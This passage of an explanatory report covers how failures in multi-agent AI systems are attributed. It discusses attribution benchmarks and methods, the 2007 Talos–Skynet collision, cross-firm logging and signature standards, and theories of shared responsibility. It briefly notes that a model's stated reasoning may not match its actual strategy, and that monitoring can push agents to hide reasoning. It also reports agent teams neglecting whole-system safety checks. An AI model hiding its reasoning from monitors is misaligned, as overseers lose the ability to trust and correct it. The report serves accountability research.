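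The researchers then tried three ways of getting the answer from a language model. The model can read the whole record and answer at once. It can also read one step at a time and stop at the first apparent mistake, or choose the half of the record that seems to contain the mistake and keep halving that part until one step is left.

GPT-4o named the right agent most often when it read everything at once (53.5 percent), and the right step most often when it read step by step (14.2 percent). Both figures average over the two kinds of team, and over tests in which the model did or didn't know the correct answer to the original question. In the algorithm's teams, whose runs have at most 10 steps, random guessing finds the right step about 19 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did worse than that when it read everything at once. On the longest Magentic-One runs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three approaches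 scored close to zero.

### Tracing an error through the record

Later methods try to separate the mistake that started the trouble from the steps that passed it on. Liao and colleagues' program, EMFA, does this in five stages, most of which rely on a language model's judgement:

1. It works out from the task what success would look like, and finds the step near the end where the failure shows.
2. It divides the trace into subtasks and draws an arrow from each step that produces a piece of information to each step that uses it.
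3. It follows the arrows back from the failure to collect the relevant steps. Then it goes through those steps in order and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
4. It keeps at most two suspects from the arrows and two from the loops.
5. It asks whether a minimal repair of each suspect would have prevented the failure. If more than one repair would have, it applies preset rules about responsibility, such as how to choose between the author of a plan and the agent that carried it out.

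In the "confirmed" case, the graph would have an arrow from the message to the shipment, which is useful for showing how the error travelled. Both steps would presumably reach stage 5 and pass the repair test, and the preset rules, not the graph, would decide between the two firms.

EMFA never reruns anything. Stage 5 is a model's opinion about what would have happened, just as the labels in Who&When are experts' opinions.

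In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) get similar accuracy by shortening the record. Their program starts from the final result, follows handoffs and repeated names or numbers backwards, and shows the model the linked steps in detail and a brief outline of the rest. They reran ten earlier methods, not including EMFA, under the same conditions, and their program beat the best of them by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points.

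In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically for the task. Their scores are the highest, but an automated process labeled their traces, so the model may have partly learned the patterns of that process.

| Test set | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | Best of the three prompts for each column, Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
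| Who&When | EMFA, Liao and colleagues | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Who&When | CoLFA, Luo and colleagues | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| TraceElephant, 220 runs | Model that can also rerun the system, Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, 1,140 runs | Handoff comparison, Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA Bench | CoLFA, Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Machine-labelled traces | Trained model, Jiang and colleagues | 81.0% | 63.3% |

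The EMFA row combines separate results for the two kinds of team. CoLFA had access to the correct answers to the Who&When questions and EMFA did not, so CoLFA's small lead is weak evidence that it works better. The LongRCA Bench results are the most discouraging. Its runs average 156 steps, and the decisive error typically comes 48 steps before the end. Always naming the role most often at fault in each of its five sources would give the right answer 40.3 percent of the time, not far below the best methods.

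As of late 2026, the best methods find the exact step in just under half of Who&When's runs and about a quarter of the long ones. They name the right agent in roughly half to two-thirds of the human-labelled runs. The teams in these runs often have more than two agents, so the figures don't apply directly to a dispute between two firms, where random guessing would be right half the time.

A more capable model doesn't obviously help. CoLFA found the right step in 46.2 percent of Who&When's runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and in 44.6 and 46.7 percent with two cheaper models.

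### Experts disagree about the answer

The low scores may be partly due to unreliable labels. When two people independently labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step 40.3 percent of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1 percent of the time. They agreed more often on the responsible role, 66.1 percent of the time. Two experts later settled the disagreements, so the final labels are probably more reliable than the initial ones, but a program that misses the official step may still have chosen one that a careful person would defend.

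For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists were asked to mark every step that helped cause the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one. Some disagreements came from different expectations of the agents rather than carelessness. In one example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so the two see mistakes in different places.

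In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks understated language models' skill at attribution by accepting only one answer. Their models ranked suspicious steps in an order much closer to the specialists' ranking than chance would produce. However, a ranking is easier to get roughly right than a single answer, and it won't satisfy two firms that each want the other ranked as most suspect.

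Fuller records help to identify the decisive step, but even a complete record may not settle which step it was. Chen and colleagues raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step from 17 to 30 percent by adding the agents' inputs and set-up to a record of their outputs. But the people who labelled LongRCA Bench had the complete histories and still disagreed, and more data would not have told them what each agent should have done. Reid and colleagues nevertheless treat difficulty in identifying the decisive step in a complete record as a record-keeping problem.

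That question is harder still when the agents come from two firms. In each of these benchmarks, the agents in a run come from one organisation and share one task, so a correct action is one that helps to complete it. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different tasks. Spoiled goods are a failure for both, but a very high price is a failure for the buyer and a success for the seller. Somebody would have to specify whose success counts before EMFA could be applied to such a case.

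### Several culprits, or none

In the truck case, where both agents tell the haulier to switch off the cooling, correcting either instruction alone would not reduce the loss, so the usual definition finds no decisive error. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to failures that no single correction reverses, by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most. This would help with some mixtures of small errors, but not with the truck case, because neither correction has any effect on its own. The usual definition also finds no decisive error when causation is diffuse. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), analyses of first mistakes leave out runs with no single decisive mistake, which makes the task look better defined than it is.

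A few researchers, including In and colleagues, no longer assume a single culprit and accept that several steps and agents can be responsible. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, go further by giving each agent a Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility and separately determining whether it breached a duty. They ran teams of agents on school mathematics problems. Each team had several solvers and an aggregator whose duty was to combine the answers in a set way. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible.

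That share is so high partly because Du and Chen planted the faults themselves and gave the aggregator a duty that would have prevented most failures. But they also found the pattern outside their experiment. In 58.7 percent of the Who&When traces, a verifier or coordinator stayed silent through the decisive error while the label named a different agent. Many of those labels might change under Chen and colleagues' definition.

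Du and Chen also simulated robot accidents, including some in which nobody was at fault. In those accidents, language models asked to find the culprit always named one, although the prompt offered "none" as an answer, while Du and Chen's own program never did. The program's perfect scores in the simulator are weaker evidence than they seem, because the correct answers there come from the same theory of causation as the program. A more telling test changed the agents' registered duties but not the causal facts, and the finding on who was culpable flipped in 69.8 percent of cases.

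### Running the failure again

The most direct way to find out what would have happened is to rerun the agent. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with a single coding agent. For each of 47 failed runs, they rebuilt the state of the agent's computer at many points and restarted the agent repeatedly from each one, for about 331 restarts per failed run. The share of restarts from a point that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success from there. The decisive step is the one where this chance falls most.

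Shen and colleagues then asked four language models, including GPT-6 Astra, to read the same runs and name the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the measured decisive step. The researchers tested 95 of the steps the models named, and at 64 of them the agent's estimated chance of success didn't fall. A human annotator did little better, since the estimate didn't fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested. So a step can look like a mistake to a reader without measurably affecting the outcome.

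Replay would fail on the "confirmed" order, although it seems suited to a dispute between two developers. Firm A's agent always uses reading X of the word, and Firm B's always uses reading Y, so the goods would spoil again if the pair were restarted from any point before the shipment. The chance of success is zero from the beginning, so no step lowers it. Shen and colleagues call such tasks doomed and set them aside because there is nothing to locate. The mismatch is between the two designs, and finding it would require replacing an agent, or at least its reading of the word, instead of restarting it.

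Replay is also unreliable. Even with one agent in a sealed software environment, Shen and colleagues could rebuild only 70 of 94 runs exactly, because the others printed values that changed each time. Chen and colleagues, who could rerun whole teams, improved step accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. To replay a deal between two firms, the investigator would need both agents in the versions that ran that day and a simulation of the warehouse and the truck, none of which a complete trace includes.

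## Reconstructing a failure from records held by two firms

In studies of decisive errors, the investigator usually has a complete trace. When agents from two firms fail together, each firm starts with only its own part of the trace. In one early and unusually well-documented case, a traffic accident between driverless cars, the two developers combined their records.

### The collision of Talos and Skynet

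On 3 November 2007, the US military research agency DARPA held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles on a disused air base in Victorville, California. Eleven driverless vehicles and a number of cars driven by people shared the streets. About four and a half hours in, a Land Rover called Talos, built by a team at MIT, collided with a Chevrolet Tahoe called Skynet, built by a team at Cornell. The two teams investigated together, and *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the collision from both vehicles' logs.

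Skynet reached the junction first. Its software had estimated the edges of the lane by drawing straight lines between GPS points, which works badly on a sharp turn, and concrete barriers took up much of the estimated lane. Small fluctuations in the laser readings kept making the path look too narrow, so Skynet braked repeatedly. Then a tracking mistake put a phantom obstacle in the lane. The software deleted it after about two seconds, but Skynet had already classed the lane as blocked and started a recovery routine. It reversed, tried the turn again and found the way blocked again. (The paper gives the reversing distance as one vehicle length in its account from inside Skynet and about three in its outside description.) The routine did not allow a second reverse, to prevent an endless loop, so Skynet started a timer and waited.

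Talos was behind Skynet and Skynet's escort car; DARPA staff followed each robot in one. A bug had made the lane in Talos's map 3 metres too wide on the left, and Talos used the extra room to drive round the escort car. Without the bug, it would have queued behind the car. At the stop line it checked for traffic from the left, found none and set off round Skynet.

Talos's software sorted whatever its lasers detected into static and moving obstacles, without identifying which were vehicles. It counted an object as moving only if the object exceeded 3.0 metres per second. The MIT team set the threshold that high because a stationary object can appear to move as the sensor's viewpoint changes. Talos kept clear of the area ahead of an obstacle only if it had classed the obstacle as moving. Skynet was standing still, so Talos planned a path between Skynet and the left edge of the lane, then a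 turn to the right to line up with the road.

While Talos was passing, a slight change in the laser readings made Skynet's path look clear, and Skynet moved off at 1.5 metres per second. Talos would have classed Skynet as moving and given way only if Skynet had been going more than twice as fast. Skynet did not account for Talos either, because Talos was outside its lane strip and Skynet's side-facing lasers could not measure speed. Skynet began tracking Talos as a moving obstacle only a second before the impact. About half a second before the impact, Talos's planner could no longer find a safe path, and Talos turned into Skynet. Both vehicles had minor scrapes and finished the race.

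Fletcher and colleagues name three contributing factors. Both vehicles had trouble identifying objects from sensor readings, so Skynet detected a phantom obstacle and Talos missed a slow vehicle. Neither vehicle anticipated what the other was about to do. Both gave too much weight to staying in lane and too little to keeping their distance. In the abstract of an earlier draft, Fletcher and colleagues write that the root causes lay in both teams' system designs.

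The published paper also lists seven faults, four in Talos and three in Skynet, and attributes all but the map bug to hard trade-offs. Talos's threshold is one example. Until June 2007, MIT's software tried to recognise cars. In one test it briefly lost track of a car at a junction, detected it again, treated it as a new arrival and sent Talos ahead out of turn. The team dropped vehicle recognition in response, and the replacement could not detect a car moving at 1.5 metres per second.

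### What one log leaves out

An investigator with only Talos's log would see a cluster of static objects shift into Talos's path. That log has no record of the phantom obstacle or the recovery routine, so the investigator could not tell why Skynet stopped or restarted. Skynet's log shows Talos as a moving vehicle for roughly the last second and contains nothing about the 3.0 metre threshold. An investigator with either log alone could easily conclude that the other vehicle caused the accident. The two logs together show that Skynet's slow restart was dangerous because of how Talos classed slow objects, and that weak spots in Skynet's sensing made Talos's route dangerous.

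The same paper shows how much of a collision one robot's log can explain. About 90 minutes earlier, Talos had collided with another robot, Caroline, and the paper describes that accident mainly from Talos's side. The account explains Talos's part well. Caroline was rolling forward slowly, but Talos's software had classed it as static. The account doesn't explain why Caroline drove towards Talos.

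The account of a near miss between two other robots, Ben and Knight Rider, changed between the draft and the published version. In the draft, Ben changed lanes into the path of a stationary Knight Rider because Ben's software did not handle that situation. In the published version, Ben had checked for space and was already changing lanes when DARPA stopped Knight Rider in front of it. The change shifts much of the fault from Ben's software to DARPA's timing. The paper thanks a member of Ben's team for information, so the correction may well have come from that team. A team involved in a failure can provide evidence that improves the attribution, but it also has an interest in changing it.

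MIT and Cornell had little reason to hold anything back. The race was a research contest, DARPA sponsored both teams, and no one had serious damage to pay for. Joint authorship gave both teams credit for a full explanation, and MIT put Talos's race logs online. The engineers who wrote the software also interpreted the logs, which matters because "static obstacle" is misleading to anyone who doesn't know about the threshold. After the Waymo and Serve collision, by contrast, the public got a video and statements from the two companies.

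### How the chain of attribution breaks

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia describe three ways in which causal attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete or scattered. The record may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to identify. Or the causation may be diffuse, in which case they would attribute the outcome to all the participating agents together. The Talos and Skynet investigation began with a scattered record, which the teams fixed by pooling their logs.

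Reid and colleagues expect a "broken attribution chain" between firms, in which each firm can log its own agent's actions but nobody can join the logs. Part of the difficulty is matching entries. The Talos and Skynet logs both recorded an impact, which the investigators could use to align them. The logs of two trading agents that handle thousands of orders a day would have no such obvious shared event, and their firms may use different order numbers, formats and clocks.

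Principal attribution, or finding who authorised an agent, can also fail. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this happens inside an organisation. Several people's agents may act through one shared account. One agent may serve several people without a record of whose task it was doing. Or the identity system may not link agents to accountable owners. They consider the technology for fixing all three problems to be mature.

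The open internet may have no body with the authority to issue identities to everyone's agents. Agents that people host themselves have no obvious issuer, and an agent that cheats one counterparty can approach the next under a new name. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Firms can therefore most realistically join their records when they deal with each other under agreed rules, such as a marketplace's terms.

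### Joining the two records

For firms in that position, Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities, a log that participants can check for alterations, and signed records from each firm. Adding a way to match entries gives a joined record four components:

- Each agent has a persistent identity that leads to a firm. Reid and colleagues want the identity to distinguish individual running copies of an agent. For a dispute between developers, it should also give the developer and software version, because the firm that deploys an agent may not have written it.
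- Both firms attach a common interaction identifier to every entry about the same deal.
- Each firm signs its own segment of the log. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can verify.
- The log is tamper-evident. One common method is to include in each entry a short fingerprint, or hash, of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. A firm could recompute its whole chain, so it should also regularly give its latest fingerprint to the other firm or a third party.

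In the "confirmed" case, suppose that Firms A and B run the agents for their customers and keep the logs. With a joined record, an investigator could look up the order number and read the two segments side by side:

| Step | Firm A's segment (buyer's agent) | Firm B's segment (seller's agent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends "confirmed" | Receives "confirmed" |
| 2 | Marks the order "on hold, payment pending" | Marks the order "binding, ship now" |
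| 3 | Waits for the buyer to approve payment | Orders the shipment |
| 4 | No entry | Records a failed delivery |

Firm A's segment alone shows an ordinary hold, and Firm B's shows an ordinary sale to a customer who was not there to take delivery. The mismatch appears only when investigators compare the two entries at step 2. They can then use the identities to find the two developers and their software versions. The joined record therefore shows what caused the failure and gives both firms something to fix, but it contains no rule about which reading the firms should have used.

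Step 2 is also the step most likely to be missing, because a log of messages alone would not record what each agent took the word to mean. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents send a structured acknowledgement of the terms before a deal becomes binding. Here one agent would write "hold until payment" and the other "ship today", which would put both readings on record. An agent that compared them could stop the deal before anything spoiled.

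### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key committed to an entry and that nobody has altered it since. As Reid and colleagues stress, the signature does not prove that the recorded action happened. Firm B could sign a statement that the goods left at noon when they sat in the warehouse until evening. The signature would stop Firm B from changing its account later, but checking that account would take outside evidence, such as the haulier's receipt or the truck's temperature record.

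Signing a log doesn't prove that it is complete. Both firms record the messages that pass between their agents, so if Firm A's log contains a message that Firm B's lacks, the gap is obvious. A signed receipt makes it even harder for the recipient to deny having received a message. But only one firm records the steps inside its own agent, so it can leave out an embarrassing step and still produce a valid signature for the rest of the log.

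A signature also does not settle who is answerable for the agent. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They are advocating their own architecture, a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person, but their distinction holds without it. If Firm A's key signed the "confirmed" message, an investigator still has to find out whether Firm A or the buyer had agreed to take responsibility for the order.

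### What current standards record at a handoff

The main protocols supply some of these components. The first stable version of A2A, the protocol for communication between agents, came out in March 2026, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives every task a unique identifier and lets related tasks and messages share an optional context identifier. Two firms could use either identifier to match their entries. But A2A leaves out the agents' reasoning by design, so a standard exchange would preserve the word "confirmed" but not how each agent interpreted it.

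Records of the exchange may not survive for long. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, warns developers that the default task store is in memory, so a restart erases it unless the operator has set up a database. The specification also allows an agent to return fewer past messages than the other agent requests. Neither choice is unreasonable for software built to complete tasks, but an investigator who arrives a month later may find no record of what the agents said.

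A2A also lets an agent sign its Agent Card, a published description of its identity, skills and address. The Linux Foundation describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare explains more accurately that the signature protects the card against alteration, and that the reader must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A card describes an agent in general and does not record what it did in a particular deal.

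The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, connects agents to tools and data, such as a warehouse's dispatch system. In the July 2026 version, which Blycha and colleagues cite as current in November, every request carries the name and version of the software making it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This would help identify which release of Firm B's agent ordered the shipment, although the software supplies its own name. The same version began phasing out MCP's built-in logging. The Model Context Protocol notes on the release candidate direct developers instead to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what happens inside software systems.

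Those notes also specify the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier from one system to the next, and the Model Context Protocol changelog for the final version includes the change. If every system passes the identifier on, one trace can follow a request from an agent to a tool and on to whatever the tool calls. This trace identifier is the closest existing equivalent to a common interaction identifier across systems. It would connect the seller's agent to the dispatch order fairly easily. Connecting it to the buyer's agent is harder because, according to Ghumare, each layer has separate instrumentation when a request crosses an A2A boundary into an agent that uses MCP. The A2A toolkit offers OpenTelemetry only as an optional extra.

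In a post on a Berkeley law blog, Srinivasan reports that OpenTelemetry has published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decision points, and that the US standards agency NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Agent identity is one of the initiative's priorities, and NIST has a concept paper on adapting existing identity standards to agents. Conventions make records easier to compare, but they don't require anyone to keep them. Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a log at every handoff of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. This would clearly improve on present practice. In the "confirmed" case, the log would identify Firms A and B and preserve the message, but it might still miss the two readings of it.

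Payment protocols use mandates, which are signed statements of what a person or firm has authorised an agent to buy. These are useful for principal attribution. Ghumare notes that payment authorisation runs alongside A2A, not inside it. The spoiled order never reached payment, so there might have been no mandate to find. If the seller's agent had required one before shipping, the loss would have been avoided.

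### Secrecy, privacy, cost and missing reasons

A purchasing agent's log may contain the highest price the buyer would have paid, which no buyer wants a supplier to see. The messages at the handoff are less sensitive because both sides have already seen them. For the rest, a firm can hand over only the fingerprints of its entries and keep the entries private. If a dispute arises, the firm reveals the relevant entries, and the fingerprints show that it has not rewritten them. Reid and colleagues mention a related technique by which an agent can prove that it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance. However, the firm still chooses what to reveal unless a neutral investigator or a court can order disclosure.

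Logs can also contain personal data that a firm has no right to pass on. Asking a language model to remove it is risky. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information roughly 40 percent of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions. They suggest having agents work with placeholders while a separate system fills in the real details. A log made this way need not contain much personal data, and the dispute over "confirmed" could be resolved without customers' names.

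Cost is a more serious objection, because firms would pay to keep records of every deal but need them only for the few that fail. Standards also keep changing. The first stable version of A2A renamed every task state, changing "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING", for example, and the JavaScript toolkit took four months to catch up. Firms on different versions have to translate their logs before they can compare them. However, a shared order number and a durable copy of the messages cost little and would be enough to start most investigations. Signed records of internal steps are easier to justify for large or irreversible commitments.

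A log may show what an agent did but not why, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The Talos and Skynet logs were informative partly because engineers had written explicit rules, such as the speed threshold, that explained the entries. An agent built on a language model may ship the goods without following any written rule. Reid and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the strategy it acts on, though they still consider it one of the best clues. They also warn that monitoring the reasoning can give agents an incentive to hide it.

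A firm can instead preserve the inputs to the decision, including the model version, the instructions and the messages, and then give the agent the same "confirmed" message many times. If the seller's agent ships in 97 trials out of 100, the investigator has good evidence of how it treats the word, whatever it wrote about its reasons. The firm must still have access to the same model to run these trials. Many firms rent their models from another company, which may have withdrawn that version by the time anyone investigates.

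## The problem of many hands

Suppose the investigator of the "confirmed" order gets both logs, the model versions and the results of the repeated trials. Everyone agrees that the buyer's agent used reading X, the seller's agent used reading Y, and both readings were causes of the loss. These findings don't settle whether anyone is to blame for the $12,000 of spoiled goods.

Thompson (1980), a political theorist, described this difficulty in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask what each official caused and chose. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or to blame all the officials collectively. Officials can offer excuses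 about what they caused or what they chose, and the main task is deciding which excuses are good.

Firms A and B have no common superior, so the hierarchical answer isn't available. Blaming them collectively is possible but settles nothing between them. That leaves Thompson's own method, with firms in place of officials. (Each firm also contains many hands, since one person may have written the agent's rules and another tested them. Treating the firm as a single party hides that problem without solving it.)

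### Nissenbaum's barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended Thompson's problem to computing. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit her work for machine learning and list the four barriers to accountability she described: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability.

When agents from different developers fail together, the people who contributed to the failure work for different firms. If two departments of one company blame each other, a manager can order both to explain themselves. Only a lawsuit or a marketplace's dispute process can force two separate firms to do the same.

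The barrier of bugs is that developers can shrug off a failure by suggesting that software errors are unavoidable. Neither firm has a bug to blame here, but each could similarly say that mismatches are bound to happen when agents from different developers trade. That is probably true in general, but this particular mismatch may still have been avoidable, and a developer who expects mismatches has good reason to make its agent check for them.

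A firm that blames the computer is normally blaming its own product, which sounds like a weak excuse. In a joint failure it can truthfully blame the other firm's product, but it is still blaming a machine rather than a person or institution. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe how twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a set of live agents. They reserve the word "responsibility" for people and institutions, and leave open who bears it for downstream harm. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) would let a court sanction the agent itself, for example by seizing its operating funds, much as maritime law lets a court arrest a ship when it can't reach the owner. This suits agents whose owners can't be found, but firms A and B are easy to find, so sanctioning their agents would mainly spare the people who designed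 them.

Ownership without liability means a firm keeps its rights in the software while denying responsibility for what the software does. If both developers disclaim liability for losses in their terms of sale, the buyer and the seller have to dispute the $12,000 between themselves.

### Conditions for blame

A person is usually to blame for a harm only if she helped to cause it, knew or should have known that it might happen, could have acted differently, and did something wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains how computing complicates conditions like these, for instance by obscuring the path from an action to its consequences. In the "confirmed" case, the path is clear and both firms helped to cause the harm. Their best excuse is that it isn't wrong to interpret an ordinary word in a reasonable way.

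A variant shows how the other conditions can fail. Firm A could change its agent's reading in an afternoon, but it has only ever dealt with sales agents that use X, so it doesn't know that "confirmed" is ambiguous. Firm B has heard of purchasing agents that treat "confirmed" as a hold, but it can't alter the shipping rule because the seller has locked it. The goods spoil as before. A single firm with both the knowledge and the control would clearly be to blame, but here each firm has an excuse because it lacks one of them.

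### The gap that one machine can open

This problem differs from the better-known "responsibility gap". Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) concerns machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias holds that responsibility requires control and that control requires knowing the relevant facts, so neither the manufacturer nor anyone else can justly bear responsibility for the delay.

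Matthias's gap can arise with a single machine from a single manufacturer. The "confirmed" failure requires two developers, but neither agent has to learn anything. Each agent did what its developer intended, and its developer could have predicted every step. Making agents more predictable would therefore narrow Matthias's gap but do little about the problem of many hands. That problem would shrink if one company controlled every agent, though Matthias's gap would largely remain. The two problems can also occur together, as when the seller's agent treats "confirmed" inconsistently.

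Some philosophers deny that technology opens new responsibility gaps. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to accommodate new kinds of machine. Matthias gives another reason for doubt in a footnote, conceding that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. The manufacturer could foresee that delays might happen, though not this particular one. A manufacturer that foresees the kind of failure usually has enough control to be responsible for it, so few commercial cases would leave a gap.

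Braham and van Hees (2009) also questioned Thompson's problem. In a draft of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, they called it too quick to conclude that joint action leaves a shortfall of individual responsibility. Their later work is less reassuring about this.

### Harm with nobody responsible

A responsibility void is an outcome that several people produce together but none of them is responsible for. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, illustrate it with two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say where. Each friend picks one of two equally likely places, they pick differently, and they miss each other. Both choices were causes under the NESS test. But Braham and van Hees also hold a person responsible only if that person had an option with a smaller chance of contributing to the outcome, and neither friend had one.

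The same test applies to the two firms. Suppose, as before, that Firm A believed one in ten sales agents used Y, and Firm B believed half of purchasing agents used X. Each firm then faced these chances of a failed deal:

| | Agent uses X | Agent uses Y | Agent asks what "confirmed" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A's estimate** | 10% | 90% | Close to 0% |
| **Firm B's estimate** | 50% | 50% | Close to 0% |

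If X and Y were the only options, Firm A chose the safer one and Firm B had nothing safer to choose. Neither is responsible, so there is a void. (Chockler and Halpern's measure assigned blame to both firms given the same beliefs, because it doesn't depend on whether a better option existed.) If either developer could also have built an agent that asks, as in the last column, both had a much safer option and both are responsible. Similarly, one might say that the friends' real mistake was forgetting to agree on a place. Whether there is a void therefore depends on which alternatives count as available and reasonable.

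Braham and van Hees also prove that voids are hard to prevent by design. They call a decision procedure complete if it never produces a void, and uniform if everyone who is responsible for any feature of an outcome is responsible for exactly the same features. They show that a procedure with both properties must have a dictator, meaning one party who can force any outcome. A company that controlled both trading agents would be a dictator in this sense, and no other firm would share responsibility. If two independent firms control the agents, then in some possible cases nobody will be responsible, or the firms will be responsible for different things. Firm B might be responsible for the goods leaving early, for example, and Firm A for nobody being there to receive them.

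The theorem doesn't show that such cases are frequent. Braham and van Hees once argued that voids are unlikely in committees, but they concede that their arguments are not very convincing in other settings. They would rather accept divided responsibility than voids, because people who are responsible for a serious harm have a reason to stop it happening again. But someone then has to weigh one firm's part against the other's, and a firm that wants to escape blame can contest every such judgement.

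### Whether two rivals can be a group

Another way to fill a void is to hold the group responsible. The standard example is a three-member committee that judges a candidate for tenure on research, teaching and service. Each member thinks the candidate fails on a different criterion. The candidate therefore passes each criterion by two votes to one, and the committee awards tenure although every member would have refused it. Da Silva (2024) observes in *Responsibility Gaps* that each voter in such a case can point to a consistent record. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that the committee itself can be responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that any member could have voted tactically to prevent the result.

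List and Pettit's answer is attractive for a committee because a committee forms judgements and acts on them as one body. Firms A and B don't do this. They never voted on what "confirmed" means, and they may never have heard of each other. Their customers agreed only on a price and a quantity, as buyer and seller. Duijf and Van De Putte describe the "problem of no hands" as one in which a group makes a decision for which no member is responsible. On that description, the problem can't arise between two firms that have decided nothing together, and the bad outcome may just be bad luck.

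Calling "the industry" responsible would not help much, since an industry can't change an agent. A standards body, though, might be the kind of group that can be held responsible. If both firms belonged to one, and its members voted to leave "confirmed" undefined, it would be reasonable to blame the body for the resulting confusion.

### A duty to expect strangers

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, distinguish backward-looking legal liability from forward-looking responsibility, citing work by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and colleagues. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that things go well from now on, and a firm can have it without having done anything wrong. Once Firms A and B learn why the goods spoiled, both plausibly have a duty to prevent another loss. The problem of many hands can arise here too, because each firm may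 wait for the other to act, or both may switch readings at once and recreate the mismatch. Each firm's duty must therefore include telling the other what it is about to change.

Custers and colleagues also distinguish a responsibility to signal a problem from a responsibility to solve it. This distinction resolves the variant in which Firm B knew about the ambiguity but could not unlock the shipping rule. Firm B could still have warned the seller. If it had a duty to do so, it can be blamed for staying silent after the goods spoil, and its lack of control over the rule does not excuse the silence.

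A more ambitious reply is that every developer who releases an agent into an open market has a duty to prepare it for unfamiliar counterparts. On this view, there was never a gap. Firm A's ignorance is no excuse, because it should have expected some sellers to use a common word differently, and Firm B should have expected the same of buyers. Each could have made its agent ask what the other side meant, or state its own terms, before committing. This reply seems right for the "confirmed" order, because the word triggered a $12,000 commitment involving perishable goods and one more message would have taken almost no effort.

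It is less convincing as a general solution. Suppose both agents do exchange terms, and both write "ship on payment", but one counts a payment when the bank authorises it and the other when the money arrives. A developer could add a check for that, and then for the next ambiguity, but at some point further checks cost more than the losses they prevent. A firm that stops there has done its duty, even though some harm will still occur. Insisting that the firm should have anticipated that harm turns the duty into a guarantee, which a firm can break without being at fault. It may be sensible to make firms pay on that basis, but it would be a mistake to say they are to blame.

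A duty to expect strangers puts most of the blame back on the developers, but it doesn't divide the blame between them. If both firms neglected to make their agents ask, each can say that a question from the other's agent would have been enough to prevent the failure. Custers and colleagues count this among their "liability gaps", in which several parties bear responsibility and all of them escape it by blaming one another.

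### Experiments with teams of agents

Experiments can partly answer whether shared responsibility makes agents less careful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. In some runs a single agent did the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. A typical combination of model and set-up had about 30 runs.

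The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 points or less with two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the average gap. The researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gap they caused. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent.

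The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with power to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety specification. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably close the gap. This gives some support to Thompson's suspicion of collective responsibility, at least for software agents.

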